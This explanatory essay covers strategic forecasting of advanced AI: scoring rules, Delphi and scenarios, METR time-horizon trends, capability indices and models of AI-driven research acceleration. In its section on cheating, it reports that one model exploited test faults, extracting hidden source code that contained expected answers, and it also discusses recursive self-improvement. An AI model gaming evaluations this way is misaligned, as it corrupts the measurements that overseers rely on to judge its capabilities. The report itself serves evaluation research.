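# Forecasting the strategic landscape of advanced AI and comparing possible actions

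## What a strategic forecast about AI has to answer

Strategic forecasting about AI means trying to work out how advanced AI could develop, how companies and states would act, and what difference a given decision would make. It is mainly for the people who run AI laboratories and the governments that fund, regulate or compete with them. Both have to act before they know how fast AI will advance or what harm it may do. The strategic landscape consists of the capabilities of AI systems, the actors, their incentives and the risks, which together determine which actions are open to these decision-makers and what those actions lead to.

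A recurring decision in AI strategy is how to proceed with frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose AI models. A laboratory or government can continue as it does now, continue while preparing to slow down if certain trigger events, named in advance, occur, or slow down at once. Someone who continues is assuming that the risk is tolerable, or that slowing would not reduce it. Someone who relies on triggers is assuming that the warning will come early enough to act on. Slowing at once makes sense only if the benefits of delay outweigh the harms.

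Public debate more often starts by asking when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The date matters because it limits what a government can do. If AGI is two years off and a government needs three years to build a way of checking that other countries have slowed down too, it cannot build the system first and then wait for a trigger before slowing down itself. But two people who agree on the date can still want opposite things done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, the American policy research institute, traces such disagreements to differences in values, available options, constraints and tolerance for risk. The two people may also hold different factual beliefs about what happens after AGI arrives.

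### From capability to action

A capability forecast might cover whether, by 2030, an AI system will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A strategic forecast also has to cover who will use such a system, when they will use it, and what harm or benefit will follow, since defenders can use the same system to find and repair their own weak points. It has to include how other actors will respond. For example, a rival laboratory may hurry out its own version, or a government may restrict access. Finally, it has to address the question most important to the decision, which is how much any of this would change if one laboratory or government acted differently.

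The later links can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory estimates a 50% chance that somebody builds the dangerous capability by 2030, an 80% chance that it goes into use by then if it is built, and a 10% chance of a serious accident by then if it is used. If the laboratory carries on as now, the risk of a serious accident by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%.

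Now suppose it slows down. If its rivals do not follow, the chance of the capability by 2030 falls only slightly, to 48%, and the chance of an accident given use rises to 12% because a less careful developer is in front. The risk rises to about 4.6%. If the rivals do follow, the chance of the capability by 2030 falls to 30%, and the chance of an accident given use falls to 8% because safety researchers have had longer to work. The risk falls to about 1.9%. On these figures, slowing down reduces the risk only if the chance that rivals follow is above roughly 23%.

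Although nobody in this example disputes the 50%, the choice depends on a number about rivals that no estimate of an arrival date provides. The calculation is also too simple to act on, because it leaves out the benefits that a delay postpones and any accidents that it pushes past 2030 without preventing.

### Three different targets

Forecasts of "AGI" often disagree because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three such events. The first is capability, when one system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability reaches widely used products or workflows. The third is societal change, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect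 on the labour market until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The gaps between these events can be long. Sarma and colleagues, drawing on the economic historian Paul David and later studies, estimate that two to four decades passed between the first use of electricity in American factories and productivity gains across manufacturing. Software spreads faster. Analysts cited by Reuters in 2023 estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. That figure is good evidence about deployment but weak evidence about social change, because opening an account is much easier than reorganising a firm. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help remove the obstacles to its own adoption, which would make the history of electricity a poor guide.

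A laboratory that "slows down" by delaying the release of a trained model slows deployment, but does nothing about risks that begin when the capability exists, such as theft of the model or damage it causes while staff use it internally. Security measures therefore have to keep pace with capability. Retraining schemes and unemployment insurance can wait until effects on jobs are measurable, provided that governments have already set up the systems to deliver them, which takes years.

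Some regulators prefer a fourth marker, the amount of computation used to train a model, because officials can observe it more easily. It is a crude proxy because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do, and a developer can design a model to stay just under a regulatory threshold.

### Forecasts, scores and scenarios

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability for an outcome that people can later check, such as "There is a 70% chance that a law requiring outside audits of frontier models will be in force in the United States on 31 December 2027." "Regulation is coming" does not qualify, because almost anything that happened later would fit it.

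The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the audit law passes. A forecaster who had given it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who had given it 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the law failed, their scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures, and some tournaments still use it.)

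The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states f, her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't control the last term, so she does best by saying what she believes, which makes the first term zero. But the score barely separates forecasts of rare disasters. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores practically zero. Over any realistic number of questions the two forecasters look equally good, although one thinks the danger is a hundred times greater and might support a very different policy.

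One score proves little about a forecaster, so researchers look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each and about 70 of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a useful forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

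Neither test can be applied to every link in the chain. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting its arrival. The last link is even harder to test, because if a laboratory slows down, nobody will ever observe what would have happened had it continued, and the formula has no outcome to subtract.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go, and it need not include a probability. In one scenario, a laboratory automates most of its own research in 2028 and keeps the resulting system secret, and a foreign intelligence service steals it before any regulator knows it exists. Without deciding how likely this is, a planner can ask who would notice the theft and what they could do that week.

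People face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that should produce them, or on how to value the outcomes. For example, one adviser might put the risk of losing control of an AI system at one in five and another at one in a hundred thousand, with no data that both would accept as settling the matter. Averaging the two gives about 10%, which neither adviser believes. Analysts may instead look for actions that do tolerably well whichever adviser is right.

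### Where the methods came from

Much of this toolkit predates the current concern with AI. Delphi, a procedure for collecting expert opinion, began at RAND in the 1950s. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* dates Olaf Helmer's work on it to the end of the decade, but *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of the method, dates it to the early 1950s and cites an early project for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

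The Delphi method was designed to keep experts apart. Dalkey (1967) observed in *Delphi* that the committee member who talks most tends to sway the group, though talking a lot has no significant correlation with knowing the subject. In a Delphi exercise, the experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back the median answer and the range of the middle half of the answers, and ask those far from the median for their reasons. They then circulate the reasons, collect counter-arguments and ask for new estimates. The final answer is normally the median, and the experts don't have to agree with it.

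The early tests were small and their results mixed. Dalkey had ten graduate students answer twenty questions with known answers, some by questionnaire and some in structured discussion. He had expected discussion to do better, but the questionnaires were slightly more accurate, although the difference was significant on only one measure. The second round of answers was more accurate than the fourth. In an earlier experiment by Brown and Helmer, a control group that reconsidered its answers without feedback was as accurate as the group that received it, which raises doubts about a method built on feedback.

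Dalkey also wrote that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision. Seven years later, another RAND publication, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), judged the conventional form of Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, with some possible value as an informal exercise.

Scenario work developed alongside Delphi. At RAND in the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote accounts of the future, including nuclear war, as if people living in it had written them. Pierre Wack took up scenarios at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil shock of 1973 made the practice famous. The evidence that it improves decisions is still mostly anecdotal, and most of the anecdotes come from Shell. Arie de Geus and his team at Shell examined the practice in the early 1980s and found that scenarios often failed to change strategy. They blamed this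 more on how managers made decisions afterwards than on the scenarios.

Forecasting tournaments added the scoring that both traditions lacked. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a contest in forecasting world events, and the organisers tracked every participant's accuracy. Some people and some methods reliably beat the baselines. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, popularised the name "superforecasters" for the most accurate generalists.

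"Macrostrategy" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, was especially interested in "crucial considerations", which are facts or arguments that would reverse a decision rather than only adjust it, as most new information would. The behaviour of rivals is one such consideration in the invented example above.

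### The RAND review and its complaint

Sarma and colleagues bring much of this together for AI. Their main complaint, which Dalkey would have recognized, is that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot learn from a probability alone what their own choices would change. A minister who hears that some disaster has a 20% chance knows how worried to be, but not whether a slowdown would lower the chance to 5%, leave it unchanged or raise it. Most of the methods in the review forecast when a capability will exist, which is the first link of the chain.

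Sarma and colleagues' remedy is to ask conditional questions, such as how the expected path of AI would differ under another investment policy or a diplomatic agreement. This is an improvement, but a conditional probability can misrepresent an action's effect. Governments may be most likely to order a pause just after a serious accident, so the probability of harm given a pause can be high even if pausing helps.

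The review should be read with some care, because language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines, which the researchers then checked and revised. They report that the drafts cited papers that did not exist, misattributed quotations and stated some claims too confidently, and that each co-author went through every reference before publication. Some inconsistencies remain. In one place "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys, means machines that outperform people at every task, but elsewhere it means machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Such differences in wording matter a great deal. In one survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question changed from high-level machine intelligence to the full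 automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues do not prescribe a choice between continuing, preparing and slowing, but their review is less neutral than it first appears. They leave the comparison of national strategies out of scope, so the review covers little of how other actors would respond. They recommend concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, but warn against treating these as commitments to a particular response. The recommendation and the warning are consistent if a trigger only obliges people to reconsider their plans, which is a weaker commitment than a laboratory's promise to slow down when a line is crossed.

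They also advise continuing to support AI research, computing infrastructure and talent, whatever one believes about timelines. Such support makes the next frontier model easier to train. They assume this is safe on every timeline, but its safety depends on what the extra capability leads to and how rivals react to it.

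## Extending measured trends in AI capability

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to measure it in successive AI models, draw a line through the results and extend it. The best-known example uses the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. This time indicates how difficult the tasks are, and the model itself usually spends several times less time on them.

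### From test results to a date

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

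METR then gives the model tools and runs it on every task several times. Each attempt passes or fails. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The probability that the model completes a task of length L is

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β to fit the curve to each model's results as closely as possible. When L equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

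For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. METR's results imply a β of about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at 1.2 hours. A user who can check the model's work and discard half of it might plan around 12 hours, but one who needs it to be right 80% of the time should plan around 1.2 hours.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of the leading models and fit a straight line. On that scale a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

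h(t) = h0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the starting date t0, and d is the doubling time.

Suppose a government wants to know when models will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This is close to the "multiweek" software projects that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for reconsidering plans. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. METR (2026) calculated in January that the doubling time was 196 days across all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The dates that follow are these:

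| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

(The last column assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. METR finds the two trends very similar.)

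The rows share a starting point, a target and an equation, so the thirteen months between the earliest and latest dates at 50% come entirely from which older models are left out. If the government had begun building a verification system in February 2026 and the work took eighteen months, it would finish in August 2027. That would be six months early on the slowest trend, so the government would have time to prepare and wait, but it would be late on the other two.

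Fitting the trend over a long window uses more data but averages in a slower period that may no longer be relevant, while a short window picks up recent changes but rests on few models. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and gives none for the figure since 2024. A rough check favours the shorter windows so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. A doubling time of 196 days would have brought the frontier to about three and a half hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. The 89-day figure comes much closer, but this is weak evidence for it because METR had fitted it to most of the same year's models.

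The 12-hour value also includes a correction that the doubling times don't. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Because it lowered the strongest models' horizons and tended to raise those of the weakest, using corrected figures for both inputs would give somewhat longer doubling times and later dates.

The starting value is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would reach one working month at the end of July 2026 if it started at 66 hours, and at the end of November 2027 if it started at 5 hours.

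### Scores, log-odds and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, give a percentage. Percentages make poor material for a straight line because they cannot go below 0 or above 100, and progress looks slow near both ends. The usual remedy is to convert a score p into its log-odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

and extend the line on that scale.

Extrapolating a benchmark score in a straight line can give a very different forecast from extrapolating its log-odds. If the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 1.8% to 4.7% in a year, gaining the same 2.9 points every year would bring it to about 13% three years later. In log-odds, the score has risen from −4 to −3, and three more years at that rate would bring it to 0, which is 50%. Near the top of the scale, the straight-line forecast is too high instead of too low. If a score has risen from 73%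 to 88% in a year, a straight line puts it at an impossible 103% a year later, while the log-odds trend puts it at 95%.

The justification comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to AI models in mathematics. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.) Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are then

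a(θ − b)

so if ability grows steadily, the log-odds do too. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. METR gets its difficulties from people's working times, whereas Epoch infers them from which models succeed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

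However, an ECI score has no meaning outside its scale, so nobody can tell from a score of 150 whether a model can manage a month-long project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a sixteen-fold increase in the horizon, in about fourteen months. But the rule comes from models within METR's range, and people now use it to estimate horizons beyond that range.

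Log-odds also need a correction for guessing and for faulty questions. Random guessing on a test with four options per question scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% represents (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%, of the possible improvement over guessing. If 5% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and without a correction the marking errors will look like a slowdown in progress. Epoch adjusts for both guessing and faulty questions in its index for WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

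### Where the yardsticks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also describe contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data, so its score partly reflects memorization.

METR's January suite has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. A government that made a 167-hour horizon its trigger therefore could not use this suite to tell whether a model had reached it.

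METR's March analysis shows how fragile time-horizon estimates become for the most capable models. If METR excludes the tasks it has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The gap comes mostly from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. This could indicate contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

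The fitted curve can overstate a model's time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also raise the horizon, because the tasks that look longest are likely to include overestimates. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%.

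But these errors affect forecast dates less than their size suggests. The drop from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes is about three quarters of a doubling, which delays the date when the trend reaches tasks of one working month by two to five months, depending on the doubling time.

Cheating by the model is a bigger problem. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

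Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, more than going from 12 hours to the 167-hour working month. Depending on the scoring rule they chose, someone could report that the model had passed that threshold or that it was nowhere near it. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That may have been sensible, but evaluators who use the trend to judge a model are less likely to notice one that departs from it.

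To measure more capable models, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

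### Reasons to trust the line, and reasons not to

The case for extrapolation rests partly on trends in the inputs used to build AI models. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and investment as evidence about the near future, and note that performance has risen fairly regularly with scale. Factories, power stations and data centres take time to build, so next year's supply of computing power can be partly estimated from what is under construction now.

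The series is also long. Even Naam, who thinks people misuse METR's chart, describes growth in the 80% horizon from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. The models METR added during 2025 broadly fitted the published trend. For instance, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released that November, to be an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Fox writes in *Explainer: The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should arguably follow this one.

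Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, is a popular precedent for such trends but a weaker one than it looks. It has lasted more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but it is famous because it lasted, and trends that stop early rarely get names. Its rate also changed. Gordon Moore first described a doubling every year, then revised this in 1975 to every two years. A forecaster could have correctly predicted exponential growth and still got the dates badly wrong.

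Trends in AI capability have already changed pace at least once. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons. The best fit overall was two separate lines, one for older models and one for the "reasoning" models that arrived in 2024, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

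These results are a reason to prefer the shorter fitting windows, at least for programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error. But a forecaster who extended the line in early 2024 could not have predicted the break. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch does not commit to a growth rate.

Another break may be under way. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders cannot examine the finding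 properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

The evidence for an acceleration depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no lasting change of pace. A government that tracks only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months after the laboratory does.

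Some people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. They reason that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks may need few new skills to do so over several months (described by Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR replies that an exponential fits the record much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but its comparison covered only models released up to March 2025.

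Supply limits would have the opposite effect. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its training computation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. The company can increase that share tenfold twice, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as its total computation. A trend fitted to the years of tenfold increases would overestimate later growth. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and no company can keep accelerating its spending forever. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

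The best-supported objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and notes that they involve no other people or agents and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. He also thinks METR's sample of human testers is far too small and biased. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR concedes much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

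The usual reply is that a constant gap between tests and real work delays the dates without changing the trend. If every estimate of how long tasks take humans were ten times too long, correcting them would shrink all the horizons tenfold and leave the doubling time the same. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels. Naam estimates that at 80% success, models manage tasks of about 9 minutes in real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also estimates that horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI, a gap of about five doublings, or fifteen months at the fastest of METR's rates. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more damaging because the slope of the trend would be wrong as well.

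OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is within METR's range. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude, and the 80% values lie well below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, it suggests that AI could soon draft a large share of a laboratory's research for people to check, while the point at which the laboratory could leave AI unsupervised is approaching much more slowly. A laboratory that plans to slow down at one of these points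 needs to specify which one, because the same trend line cannot be used to forecast both.

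## Modelling AI progress from compute, research effort and automation

A trend line has only one input, the date, so forecasters can't use it to work out what would happen if a government limited the supply of AI chips or if AI systems took over most AI research. To study changes like these, they build models in which progress depends on its causes, such as computing power ("compute"), the number of researchers and the share of their work that AI does. They can then change one cause and recalculate. But such a model needs values for quantities that nobody has measured well, and some of these determine the result.

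### From brain comparisons to automated research

Early modellers compared computers with the brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and used that estimate to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. This history comes from *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, describes its own model and earlier ones.

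Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates the compute needed to train a system like the human brain, then forecasts how much compute developers will have for training and how fast algorithms will improve. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the compute counts as a doubling of compute. Forecasters call training compute multiplied by software efficiency "effective compute". The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount required. Cotra's median date for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

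Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, a number invented for illustration. If training compute quadruples every year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in 3.7 years.

Researchers produce the software improvements that this calculation takes as given, and AI may come to do much of their work. Tom Davidson added this effect in his Full Takeoff Model of 2023. He kept a training requirement like Cotra's and divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. An important input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. At each step, the model calculates the amount of research done from the share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers.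 It then converts that research into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With updated figures, the same equations give a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the training requirement and the effect of automation in much the same way, and gives 2034 at its median settings.

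The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. The forecaster picks the time horizon at which an AI system could replace a laboratory's entire coding staff, and the model extends the trend to estimate how much effective compute that requires. Its other inputs include the leading laboratory's future compute and staff, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research. After coding is automated, the model simulates the automation of "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, the model simulates AI systems improving themselves until they reach superintelligence or progress stalls for lack of compute. It outputs a set of dates with probabilities.

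### The feedback loop in its simplest form

Let A be the level of AI software and X the total research effort that people and machines have ever put into it. The simplest assumption is that

A = X^r

where r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling A takes twice as much total research. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much, because good ideas run out faster.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling A also doubles the amount of research done each month. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the work goes twice as fast. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

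2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of them adds up to only 4.8 years. Taken literally, the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good by then. No real algorithm can do that, so the formula can only describe the period before physical limits take hold.

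The formula also leaves out compute for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and better software doesn't give them more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments have to wait for chips, doubling A will less than double the research done each month.

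If research output grows as A^α, with α below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last, so doublings speed up only if r × α is greater than 1. With r at 1.5 and α at 0.5, the product is 0.75 and each doubling takes 12% longer than the one before. With the same returns to research, doublings would speed up if a shortage of chips did not hold α below 1.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

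Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify this condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

They estimate r from past growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient every year while research inputs also roughly tripled, which puts r at 1. They split α into two parts. The first is how much better software raises AI capability. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The second is how much extra capability raises research output. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large the effect must be for the loop to sustain itself. If r is 1, each point on the index must raise research output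 by at least 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. A figure of 9% makes α about 0.56. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed, each doubling of software would take about 35% longer than the last.

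That result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker, but they also believe the 9% figure, an average over the whole period, is rising. The value of r is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. Using that instead of threefold raises r to 2.1 and r × α to 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

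An acceleration might also end. If a training run has two stages that cost the same and AI can speed up only one of them, AI can at most halve the cost of the run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help to pick apples. Many observers think the agents currently reach only the low-hanging fruit. AI may also get much better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the work that most of the economy needs.

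A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while laboratories keep adding staff and chips, because AI's help adds to that growth. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up, mostly because of AI, is therefore compatible with the 9% estimate. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues omits a second loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. They expect this loop to work more slowly.

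### What laboratories report about their own research

Laboratories could supply the missing evidence on research output, and they have begun to publish some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that account ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models.

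The programmer Willison (2026) describes a chart published by OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This is useful evidence of how much the agents contribute, because a company that spends well will spend more on inputs that contribute more. But the spending reflects what OpenAI believes the agents are worth, and OpenAI could be wrong.

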